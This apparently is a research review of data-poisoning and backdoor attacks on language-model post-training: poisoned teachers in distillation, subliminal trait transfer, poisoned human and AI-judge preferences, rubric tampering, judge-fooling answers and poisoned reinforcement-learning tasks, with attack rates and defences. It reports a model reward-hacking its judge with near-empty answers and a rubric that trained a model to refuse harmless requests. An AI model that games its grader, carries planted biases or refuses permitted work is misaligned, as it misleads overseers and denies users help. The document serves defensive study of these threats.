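The best evidence that synthetic data lowers exposure comes from *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* by Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a few thousand examples, 2% of them poisoned. Some of the poisoned examples made the model express a fixed opinion of a politician, give a wrong value for a mathematical constant or recommend one company, and the rest planted backdoors. They then gave these poisoned teacher models new prompts from the same public datasets and counted the answers that contained poisoned content.

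The attacks generally worked on the teachers, and most of the backdoors appeared in over 85% of tests that included the trigger. Yet in the team's main comparison, less than 0.1% of the teachers' new answers contained any poison. Across all the ordinary attacks, the share ranged from zero to 1.1%.

A poisoned teacher mostly misbehaves when a prompt contains the trigger or touches the poisoned topic, and developers' prompts rarely do either. Liang and colleagues searched over 4.3 million prompts from three public post-training datasets. For four pairings of a topic and a dataset, prompts relevant to the topic made up 0.00%, 0.09%, 0.23% and 0.24% of the total. Poisoning the teacher more heavily would not change these shares, because the attacker does not choose the prompts.

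This protection is strongest against backdoors with an unusual trigger. If no clean prompt contains the trigger, the student never sees it together with the planted behaviour and so can't learn the link. A poisoned topic is more of a concern, because a small share of a large dataset can still be a lot of examples. The dataset with the 0.24% share holds 939,343 prompts, so about 2,250 of them are relevant, compared with 12 in a set of 5,000. Souly and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 needed only 50 to 90 examples, and a topic can work as a trigger. A developer who had a poisoned teacher answer the whole dataset might collect more than enough poison.

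An attacker who knows what the teacher will be asked has a much better chance of influencing the student. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) poisoned 25 of the 10,000 examples they used to train the teacher, Google's Gemma 2 9B, so that it advertised a fictitious shop when it summarised product reviews. They then trained the student, a smaller Gemma model, on 5,000 of the teacher's answers. The teacher inserted the advertisement into 69.4% of review summaries and the student into 76.9%. Neither did so on other tasks, and both scored about as well as clean models on a standard knowledge test.

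The prompts probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Review summaries were one of ten equally common tasks in the student's data, so 10% of its prompts could elicit the planted behaviour. That is over 40 times the largest share that Liang and colleagues measured. Chaudhari and colleagues assume that the attacker bribes contractors who write the teacher's training data. This attack would work best on a teacher used for a narrow task, such as a model that a developer uses only to summarise contracts, because it will receive thousands of prompts on the same subject.

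The student can also show the poisoned behavior more often than its teacher. With 50 poisoned examples spread over several tasks, the teacher advertised the shop in 5.6% of its answers on unfamiliar tasks, while the student did so in 33.4%. Testing the teacher before using it would therefore underestimate how often the student advertises the shop.

### Poison designed to spread

Liang and colleagues also built an attack that does not depend on relevant prompts. It hides the attacker's text inside normal answers on many subjects in the teacher's training data, whereas an ordinary attack adds separate poisoned examples. The teacher therefore learns to add the text whatever the prompt is about.

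Although only 2% of the teacher's training examples were poisoned, up to 86% of its new answers contained the planted opinion of the politician, up to 88% contained the company recommendation, and up to 62% contained the wrong constant. When the team adapted backdoor attacks in the same way, between 22% and 67% of the answers contained the attacker's content. The team also trained five models in sequence, each on data from the one before. Ordinary poison lost much of its effect after the first model, but the spreading version kept its success rate.

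However, poison that appears in most answers should be easy to notice. Someone who reads twenty answers on unrelated topics will probably notice if a sentence praising the same company keeps turning up. Liang and colleagues tried to hide the planted text by having a language model blend it into its surroundings. A detector that looks for sudden changes in the text's predictability caught 87% of crude insertions but only 29% of blended ones, and wrongly flagged about 14% of clean examples. But blending also made the poison spread less. In one comparison, the share of answers with the planted opinion fell from 58% to 23%.

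Some backdoors were also weaker in the teacher when designed to spread. The ordinary version of a backdoor that made the model refuse requests worked in every triggered test, but the spreading version worked in only 58%. Mixing the two versions restored the backdoor's strength in the teacher, though the team says this doesn't guarantee a strong backdoor in the student. All these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters.

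### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in July 2025 and later published the work in *Nature*. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises the original experiment. The researchers instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write data with no apparent connection to owls, such as number sequences. A student fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer owls too.

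The original explanation assumes that the teacher and student start from the same base model. The teacher is the base model plus a small change that makes it prefer owls. That change slightly alters everything the teacher writes, including its choice of numbers. When a copy of the base model is trained to imitate those numbers, its parameters move partly towards the same change. A different base model stores its knowledge differently, so training on the same numbers should not shift it towards preferring owls.

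The signal seems to be concentrated in a small share of tokens. At most positions in a text, a teacher with a preference would predict much the same token as one without it. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), students that trained only on the 12% of tokens where two differently biased teachers disagreed showed slightly more transfer than students that trained on everything. Removing those tokens from training left 14% of the effect. Developers would find it hard to filter out such tokens, because they don't usually have a second copy of a suspect teacher with a different bias for comparison. More data can also strengthen the trait. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measure of the trait rose from 2.0 to 8.5 as the dataset grew from 10,000 to 60,000 examples.

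Later experiments found some transfer through numbers between different base models, but it was much weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A student built on the same Qwen model and trained on these sequences named cats 57% to 80% of the time, depending on the settings. A Llama student did so only a few percent of the time, up from zero before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), however, found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

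Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, distinguished different meanings of "the same base model". They mostly used models with only 160 million parameters, and counted the runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student. With identical base models, 97% of runs passed this test, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those that passed. When the models differed in both their random starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A shared base is therefore not strictly necessary, but the preference transferred much more often and more strongly with one.

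Many developers will meet this condition without trying to. A company that uses its current model to write training data for the next one may build both on the same pretrained model, as Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI has done. An intruder who changed the current model's instructions could then influence the next one through data that looks harmless.

Most experiments test what such an intruder could pass on by using preferences for animals, which are harmless and easy to measure. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors can also pass through unrelated answers. In one test, a teacher model that had learned to count letters answered ordinary questions. A student model built on the same base model and trained on those answers improved at counting letters by about 17 percentage points. A student from another model family did not improve.

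Backdoors pass less reliably from teacher to student when the student sees only text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a backdoor that made a teacher refuse requests passed weakly or not at all through the teacher's written answers. It passed much more strongly when the student also learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors do not reliably pass to the student even when it learns from these probabilities, although a backdoor designed to survive this training did. Developers usually have to run the teacher themselves to get the probabilities, so this route matters most for in-house and open models.

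Some developers now have the student write the text and use the teacher's probabilities to correct it. Tang and colleagues found that a preference still passed from teacher to student in 26 of the 30 pairs of different models they tested this way. Filtering the training text would detect little, because the teacher did not write it.

### Phantom Transfer

The number experiments seem to leave a developer with two defences, which are to use a teacher from another model family or to rewrite the teacher's answers. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested both on more realistic data in *Phantom Transfer*. They instructed a teacher, either Google's Gemma 3 12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to admire a target and keep its answers short. The four main targets were Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. The teacher then answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general instructions.

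The team removed any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for each target, such as "Parliament" for the United Kingdom. A language model that had been told about the attack then checked each remaining answer three times, and the team discarded the answer if the model found admiration for the target in any check. The remaining data appeared to teach only brevity. After fine-tuning, the team asked each student model 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, country or religion, and recorded how often it named the target.

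Student models from other families often acquired the preference, but its strength was hard to predict. Among three that learned from Gemma 3's answers, the share naming Reagan ranged from 6% for Gemma 4 12B to 96% for Qwen3 14B. For Catholicism, it ranged from 12% to 40%. All three scored zero after training on clean data. GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, possibly because its own training made it less likely to respond as a Stalin supporter.

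Of the 11 defences that the attack reportedly survived, one was only a control, which removed 10% of the examples at random. The others included searches for unusual words, reviews by language models, four statistical methods that look for clusters or outliers, and a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison. In the strictest review, a language model received a full description of the attack and the target, and flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the examples. The same kinds of check caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, so they were reasonable tests.

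The table shows how often two students named the target after training on Gemma 3's answers.

| Student and target | 10% removed at random | Review with full knowledge of the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
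| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing lowered the average from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% for GPT-4.1 mini, though it did not reliably remove the preference. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from even the strongest defences as marginal, which seems too dismissive of these results. The trained classifier cut the Stalin result for GPT-4.1 mini to zero but left the other three targets between 34% and 56%. Each test had only 50 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

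The share of altered data matters more for judging who could carry out this attack. The biased teacher wrote every answer in the dataset unless the team states otherwise. When the team mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. For example, 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. A contractor who supplies 0.3% of a dataset would therefore probably achieve little, whereas someone who controls the main teacher could alter nearly all the answers.

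The attack also worked better with more open-ended prompts. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories, the student named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts. The team suggests that models learn similar associations between style and subject during pretraining, so a teacher with a preference for Britain may use words that other models also associate with Britain. Open-ended prompts leave more room for such words. If this explanation is right, the attack should be weaker on mathematics and code, where correct answers allow less choice of words, but the team did not test this.

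They did test a backdoor, which made the student favour Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned a certain politician. Half of the student's 50,000 training examples were poisoned, and the backdoor also survived review and paraphrasing. Checking the finished model sometimes worked better than checking the data. Another language model read the students' answers to direct questions about their preferences and judged that something was wrong in every test of the ordinary attack, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. This method was much less effective against the backdoor, because the questions did not include the trigger.

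### What rewriting keeps

Developers also have models rewrite human-written text to improve its quality, which could remove poison that a web author or contractor put there. The clearest measurements come from a study of web comments by Graf and colleagues. They put four kinds of poison into pages that had passed their quality filters, then had GPT-4o mini rephrase each page, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia. Each test used between 257 and 310 pages.

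Gibberish almost disappeared, as did word-for-word repetition of a question, which survived on 1.0% of the pages. About two-thirds of the false claims survived, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence even if it is false.

For the fourth kind, a backdoor for harmful requests, the harmful answer survived on 70% of the pages, but the trigger survived on only 6.7%. Without the trigger, a student might learn to give harmful answers in general, which is easier to detect. Rewriting therefore protects well against backdoors that use a strange string of characters. An attacker could instead use a topic as the trigger, as Draganov and colleagues did. Graf and colleagues tested pretraining pages, so the exact rates may not hold for the shorter and cleaner examples in post-training.

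The rewriting model can also introduce its own bias. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 nano that preferred a particular animal paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Student models trained on the paraphrases acquired some of these preferences, even though a second model had checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Using one model to clean a whole dataset protects against many small contributors, but it gives whoever controls that model influence over every example.

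### Teachers that corrupt their own answers

A developer who trains on answers from another company's model also depends on that company not to tamper with them. Many AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on such answers, and a company could discourage this by making some of them wrong. Jiang (2026) writes in *DistillGuard* that providers have explored deliberate poisoning for this purpose, but names none that has used it.

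Jiang measured how much wrong answers in model-written training data harm a model trained on it. Qwen3 14B answered 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 on general subjects. For 5%, 15% or 30% of the prompts, Jiang replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one from the same model, then trained a smaller Qwen model on the results.

| Share of answers corrupted | Mathematics problems solved | Programming problems solved | Conversation score out of 10 |
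|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| 5% | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 |
| 15% | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 |
| 30% | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 |

Even corrupting 30% of the answers barely changed the student's mathematics and programming scores. Its conversation score fell steadily, but part of that decline may be chance, because the score varied between 8.08 and 8.41 in other runs where a model only paraphrased the teacher's correct answers. Corrupting answers would also harm the provider's honest customers, since the teacher's own accuracy in mathematics fell by almost a quarter at the 30% rate. Returning only final answers, without the reasoning, reduced the student's mathematics score far more, to 31.4%, but the teacher's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%.

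These results suggest that scattered errors are a weak threat, at least for one pair of models from the same family. Each wrong answer is to a different problem, so the errors do not reinforce a single behaviour. A developer can also remove many errors by checking the mathematics against known answers and running the code.

Instead of introducing random mistakes, a provider could instruct its model to favour one product or political view in every answer to a customer it suspects of copying. Jiang did not test this, but Phantom Transfer shows that such a bias could survive inspection and pass to a student model from another model family. The customer would have few ways to tell that other customers were getting different answers. The same risk arises when contractors secretly paste in a chatbot's answers.

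### Who loses access and who gains it

Contractors who used to write answers lose most of their influence when a model writes them instead. A contractor who helped train the teacher model can still poison it, but the attack usually works only if the developer's prompts touch on the subject it targets. But contractors, users and creators of public datasets may still write those prompts. An attacker who has poisoned the teacher and can also submit prompts could include the trigger or topic in them, which would remove much of the protection that Liang and colleagues measured.

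Outsiders who publish on the web find it harder to plant a backdoor with an unusual trigger when a model rewrites their text, because rewriting usually destroys the trigger. They still have a fair chance of getting false claims into the rewritten data. If the teacher model is an agent that browses the web, they may also be able to mislead it while it works.

People who can change the teacher or its instructions gain the most. They include its developer, employees who run the generation program, and anyone who breaks into the system. Each of InstructGPT's 40 contractors wrote only a small share of the answers, but someone who adds a line to a teacher's hidden instructions can affect every answer it writes. The Phantom Transfer experiments suggest that reading those answers may not expose the change. A company can protect one set of instructions more easily than it can supervise 40 people,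 but only if it runs the teacher itself.

It is unclear how far these results apply to leading developers. Most of the student models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the experiments usually ended after one round of fine-tuning. A commercial model goes through further training on preferences and tasks, which might weaken a planted behaviour. None of the experiments ran poisoned data through the filters that a leading developer uses. Those filters could be better or worse than the ones the researchers built, and in some tests the researchers knew exactly what they were looking for.

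Developers can look for a biased teacher without knowing the bias in advance. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for a written instruction that would explain the data. In the standard number experiments, their method reliably recovered an instruction that named the teacher's hidden trait. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) instead trains separate students on data from independent sources and checks at each step of an answer whether they agree, so that a bias from a minority of the sources is less likely to appear in the answer. Individual students can still learn the bias, and the method helps only if the sources are independent, which they may not be if several rely on the same teacher.

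## Experiments on preferences and scores given by AI judges

In AI feedback, a model does the rating that contractors did by hand for InstructGPT. The developer describes a good response in a list of principles or a rubric, then gives this text to a judge model with a prompt and two responses. The judge picks the better response. The developer can use these choices to train a reward model, or to train the language model itself through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. A judge can also score single responses during reinforcement learning, or compare an answer with a known solution and return a yes or no.

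When an AI judge replaces human raters, the rankings depend on a few texts and one model instead of thousands of individual ratings. Someone who edits a general rubric can therefore affect the rankings for every prompt, not just the prompts assigned to one contractor.

### How much poison human feedback needed

Before AI judges became common, Rando and Tramèr measured what a dishonest annotator could achieve (*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, 2023). They used Anthropic's public preference data and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their simulated annotator tried to plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to harmful prompts and marking the more harmful of two responses as better.

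Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, reduced the smaller reward model's accuracy at picking the safer response from 73% to 43% when the trigger was present. Poisoning 4% reduced it to 30%. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74% even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so ordinary testing would not have detected the poisoning.

Getting the behaviour into the final model took about ten times as much poison, at 5% or roughly 2,100 comparisons. The annotator controls neither the responses nor the scores during reinforcement learning. A 3% share was enough when the team trained for two passes instead of one, or when the attack covered a single topic. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poison matters more than the count, while Souly and colleagues found the opposite for fine-tuning. But Rando and Tramèr never varied the size of the dataset, so their experiment can't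 settle which matters more.

In Anthropic's 2022 pipeline, the most prolific workers each supplied about 4% of the data, so two of them together could have passed the 5% threshold. This assumes that nobody checked their labels and that the developer reused their prompts in reinforcement learning, as Rando and Tramèr did.

Later work suggests that some attackers need less poisoned data. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough with DPO, and *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that flip only 0.3% of the labels. Both figures depend on choosing the most influential examples, and in the DPO study the attacker could see inside the model. A contractor could not choose examples as well. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many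 of them.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned randomly chosen examples, which is closer to a contractor's position. With DPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the attack needed 2% of the preferences to be poisoned to succeed every time. Poisoning only the earlier fine-tuning data had no lasting effect, because DPO on clean preferences suppressed the backdoor. Poisoning both stages worked best. With 0.5% of the fine-tuning refusals poisoned (about 22 examples), the attack needed only 1% of the preferences.

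The combination mattered even more when Sanderson and colleagues used a reward model and reinforcement learning. Poisoning 5% of the preferences had almost no effect alone, but it succeeded in the larger models when 2% of the refusals were also poisoned. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned their fine-tuning data, although they say their attack works without this. The two teams used different models and fine-tuning sets, which may explain the disagreement. If Sanderson and colleagues are right, the 5% figure holds only for an attacker who can poison both the fine-tuning data and the preferences.

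All these attacks on preferences need a false label on a comparison that contains the trigger. With AI feedback, an AI judge labels the comparisons instead of human annotators. A contractor or user who writes prompts can still include a trigger, but a sound judge will still choose the safer response. To get the false label, the attacker has to corrupt the judge, its rubric or the text it reads.

### Backdoors in the judge

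In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned the data used to train a judge. In their main test, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B to score answers from 1 to 5, with 10% of its training examples poisoned. They also trained a second model to include the trigger in every answer. The table shows the judge's scores for the second model when the trigger was a rare word.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker controls | Average score before and after | Share of answers given top marks afterwards |
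|---|---|---|---|
| Author of web content | The text of some examples | 1.3 → 2.3 | 1% |
| Dishonest annotator | The text and scores of a random subset | 1.4 → 3.0 | 25% |
| Insider, or supplier of a ready-made judge | The text, the scores and the choice of examples | 1.5 → 4.9 | 94% |

The study's best-known result, that poisoning 1% of the data can triple a score, assumes the insider's level of access. The web author's attack was weak, and it slightly lowered the score with two less conspicuous triggers, based on style and sentence structure. The annotator's results varied a lot. With a style trigger, the judge gave top marks to 85% of answers, but the attack had no effect on how often the judge chose the attacker's model when comparing pairs of answers. The attack also reduced the judge's ordinary accuracy, which a developer would probably notice.

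Averaging the parameters of two judges built on the same base model removed the insider's backdoor completely, even though both judges were poisoned. More training on clean data reduced the share of top marks from 94% to 6%. Showing the judge five worked examples reduced it only to 75%.

Tong and colleagues did not train a model on the poisoned scores, which is the step that matters most for post-training. A model in training would hardly ever write a strange trigger word by chance, so it would rarely earn the false reward. The attacker would have to put the trigger in the training prompts or choose one that models often produce anyway, such as a writing style. Either might work. When the insider placed the trigger in the instruction instead of the answer, the judge still gave top marks 60% of the time.

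### Changing only the rubric

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang et al., 2026) tests an attack that edits only the judge's rubric. The attacker can run the judge on small samples of comparisons that humans have already labelled, but can't change the judge's parameters or the responses. An automated search rewrote the rubric many times and kept versions that still passed the developer's benchmark but made the judge's choices differ most from human preferences on a different set of comparisons, where the developer would later use the judge.

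The table shows the agreement of the judge, Qwen3 14B, with human preferences on those later comparisons. The middle column gives results for a rubric tuned only to do well on the benchmark, with no intention to cause harm.

| Later comparisons | Original rubric | Tuned on the benchmark | Altered by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, "Real" set | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness, "Creative" set | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
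| Harmlessness, RMB set | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF set | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

In the worst case, the judge's agreement with people fell from five comparisons in six to little more than half. At least 28% of its labels in that case must have changed from right to wrong, while its score on the benchmark rose by two points. In blind comparisons, human reviewers and other models tended to prefer the altered rubrics to the originals. Most of the damage carried over when Ding and colleagues gave the same rubrics to two other judges, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3.

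Ding and colleagues also used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on labels from the original and altered rubrics, then had an independent model compare the trained models' responses. On the later comparisons, it preferred the model trained with the altered rubric only 40% to 42% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. On the harmlessness benchmark that the rubric had passed, the figure was 34%. One altered rubric favoured brevity so strongly that the trained model gave one-word answers when the user needed a short explanation. Another treated refusal as the safest choice, and the trained model refused harmless requests. The damage does not depend on a trigger, so a developer who tested the finished model widely enough could see it.

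The defences helped a little. A majority vote of three judges reduced the loss on the "Real" set from 9.5 points to 5.8, and checking the rubric against a second benchmark reduced it to 4.3. On the RMB set, the vote reduced the loss from 27.9 points to 25.7, and the check against a second benchmark made no difference.

Outside contractors now write many rubrics as part of the tasks they sell. One founder told Barber and Denain that creating good tasks depends more on domain knowledge and prompting skill than on machine learning expertise, which favours hired specialists over a lab's own researchers. But a specialist's rubric presumably covers one task or a small group of them, whereas Ding and colleagues altered a general rubric that applied to every comparison. A hostile specialist would control all the scores on a few tasks. They would have to write a large share of the rubrics to match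 the attack in the experiment, or gain access to the general principles, which the developer has more reason to keep in-house.

### Answers that win undeserved scores

A judge can also be fooled by the answers it grades. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, was comparing the answers of the model being trained with known solutions. The model stopped solving problems and produced only the kind of phrase that introduces a solution, and the judge marked these phrases correct.

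The team then tested ten nearly empty answers, some of them a single punctuation mark, on judges from several companies. Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of these answers and Qwen2.5 72B accepted 67%. Commercial models accepted fewer, with averages of 15% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6% for o1, though GPT-4o and Claude both accepted more than half in their worst cases. All of these models are now old, so the study can't show how often current ones make the same mistake.

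Retraining the judge was the most effective fix. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these openings as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty answers and agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. Among the Qwen models, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter judges did worse than the 7- and 14-billion ones. Having the judge write out its reasoning and vote over five attempts helped the largest model somewhat but raised a smaller one's average error from 13% to 40%.

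This was a case of reward hacking, not an attack. An outsider could exploit such a weakness only if their text ended up in the answers the judge reads. This could happen if the developer collected the answers from other people, or if the model copied text from a document.

Studies of text addressed to the judge usually assume that the attacker writes the answer being judged. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. In one study it describes, such attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on average against open models, and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Changing the judge's own instructions succeeded more often than hiding text in an answer, by an average of 15 percentage points. In another study, judges that compared two answers were harder to fool than judges that scored each answer.

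The best defence in the survey was a committee of seven different models, which cut the attacks' success rate to between 10% and 19%. Ding and colleagues got poor results from voting, but against a different kind of attack. A committee helps when its members have different weaknesses, as they may when the attack is a manipulative sentence. If they all follow the same altered rubric, they tend to make the same mistakes. Zhao and colleagues tried repeated votes by one model, which doesn't add different judges.

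### Poisoned or merely biased

A judge that scores wrongly is poisoned if someone deliberately caused the errors, and biased otherwise. In the SafeRLHF row of the table above, ordinary tuning on the benchmark lowered agreement by 4.7 points and the deliberate attack lowered it by 7.1, so a developer could not infer sabotage from a drop of that size.

The best-documented case from a leading lab involved a biased reward signal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward signal meant to encourage a selectable "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI does not say whether an AI judge produced the signal.

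The habit spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it. As creature words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Some of the model's answers then went into fine-tuning data, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5. An attacker who biased a reward could therefore affect later models through data that people don't usually think of as feedback.

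OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025 but found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. It removed the signal and filtered the data. The investigation worked because the odd words were easy to count and appeared in ordinary use. For example, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. With a backdoor, users would have nothing to report until someone used the trigger, and a slight preference for one company's products would be much harder to spot than an odd word.

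### Auditing a judge, and attacking one that is private

AI feedback makes audits easier. A developer can save the judge, the rubric and the comparisons, then run them again with an older rubric or a different judge and look at every label that changed. Doing the same with human rankings would mean hiring people to repeat the work. If the rubric is a handful of general principles, several employees can also approve each edit. But Ding and colleagues' reviewers liked the harmful rubrics, so careful review is not enough. The developer also needs human labels from the areas where it will use the judge, since Ding and colleagues learned little from passing a benchmark drawn from elsewhere.

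AI feedback is less vulnerable than human ratings to a dishonest annotator, but it is more dangerous if someone gains control of the judge or its general rubric, because one flaw then affects every score.

The experiments probably overstate what an outsider could do to a leading lab's private judge. Most used open models, and many let the attacker test changes against the judge's scores. An outsider normally can't do this with a private judge and may not know which model or instructions it uses. Al Masoud and colleagues cite a benchmark in which changing only the prompt shifted a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so an attack tuned to one set of instructions may fail with another.

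Secrecy is only a partial defence, however, because attacks can transfer between judges. One study in the survey used a 3-billion-parameter model to find short phrases that raised scores, and the phrases also worked on GPT-3.5. Zhao and colleagues fooled every general-purpose model they tried with the same ten answers. An outside rubric writer could likewise practise on an open model, since the altered rubrics also worked on judges they were not designed for. The writer may also learn something about how the private judge behaves from the customer's requests for revisions.

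## Experiments on purchased reinforcement learning tasks and environments

A poisoned fine-tuning example contains the response the attacker wants the model to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, so an attacker who controls a task or its grader can teach the model to behave badly without writing any bad responses.

### How a reward changes the model

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

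advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards vary. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a billing program, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If two attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the two passing attempts more probable and that of the six failing attempts less probable, in proportion to their advantages.

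A successful attempt has more effect on training when successes are rare. If only one of the eight attempts passes, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Every word of an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped to solve the problem. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) exploited this in decentralised training, where several participants pool their models' attempts. Dishonest participants supplied a quarter of the attempts, which solved mathematics problems correctly but included an irrelevant phrase. After about 40 training steps, the honest participants' models put the phrase in almost every answer. A company that sells tasks can't submit attempts like this, but it can influence which of the model's own attempts earn a reward.

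Suppose all eight attempts repair the billing program, and two happen to use a code library that the task's author controls. A grader that checked only the repair would pass all eight, so the model would learn nothing. If the author adds a test that passes only with that library, the two attempts that use it get an advantage of 1.73, and the model becomes more likely to use the library again.

This works only if the model already does what the attacker wants some of the time. If it uses the library in 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts would include at least one that uses it, so the model would learn nothing about the library from most groups. The task's author could raise that share by wording the task to encourage the behaviour.

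Sanderson and colleagues are more reassuring about this kind of training. They call GRPO with rule-based rewards "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction" because it uses no preference labels that an outsider could falsify. That is correct, but the absence of preference labels doesn't prevent poisoning by whoever writes the tasks and rules.

### Two hundred poisoned prompts

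In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could do by adding tasks without changing the program that checks the answers. They trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science or programming problems, using GRPO with groups of eight. Each training set had 200 poisoned problems and 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary ones, so 1.5% to 2.4% of the problems were poisoned.

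Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request. Long instructions linked the two so that a model that refused the request would also stop before solving the problem. The checker graded only the answer to the problem, so it correctly failed refusals and passed responses that complied and got the answer right. All five models had some safety training, but each still complied occasionally, and rewarding those responses made them more common.

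The table shows how often two of the models produced harmful responses to new requests. The last column gives results with the trigger, which in this attack is the set of linking instructions.

| Model and training subject | Original model | After clean training | After training with 200 poisoned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, science | 9.0% | 11.5% | 72.9% |
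| Llama 3 8B, programming | 9.0% | 11.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 13.9% | 15.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, programming | 13.9% | 15.2% | 64.3% |

The final figure was at least 60% for all five models in all three subjects. The poisoned models also did about as well on ordinary tests as the clean ones. For example, Qwen2.5 7B solved 65.0% of the mathematics problems after poisoned training and 64.7% after clean training.

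These figures overstate the effect in two ways. Guo and colleagues gave each model eight tries at every request and counted a success if any response was harmful. A model that complied in just 16% of single tries could reach Llama's 75.7%. The starting figures also seem to come from requests without the trigger, although the trigger's instructions can sometimes get past a model's safety training on their own. In a separate test, adding them to the original Qwen2.5 7B's prompts raised its average from 14% to 23%. The poisoned version reached 65% on the same test, so training added about 42 points, rather than the 53 that the table suggests.

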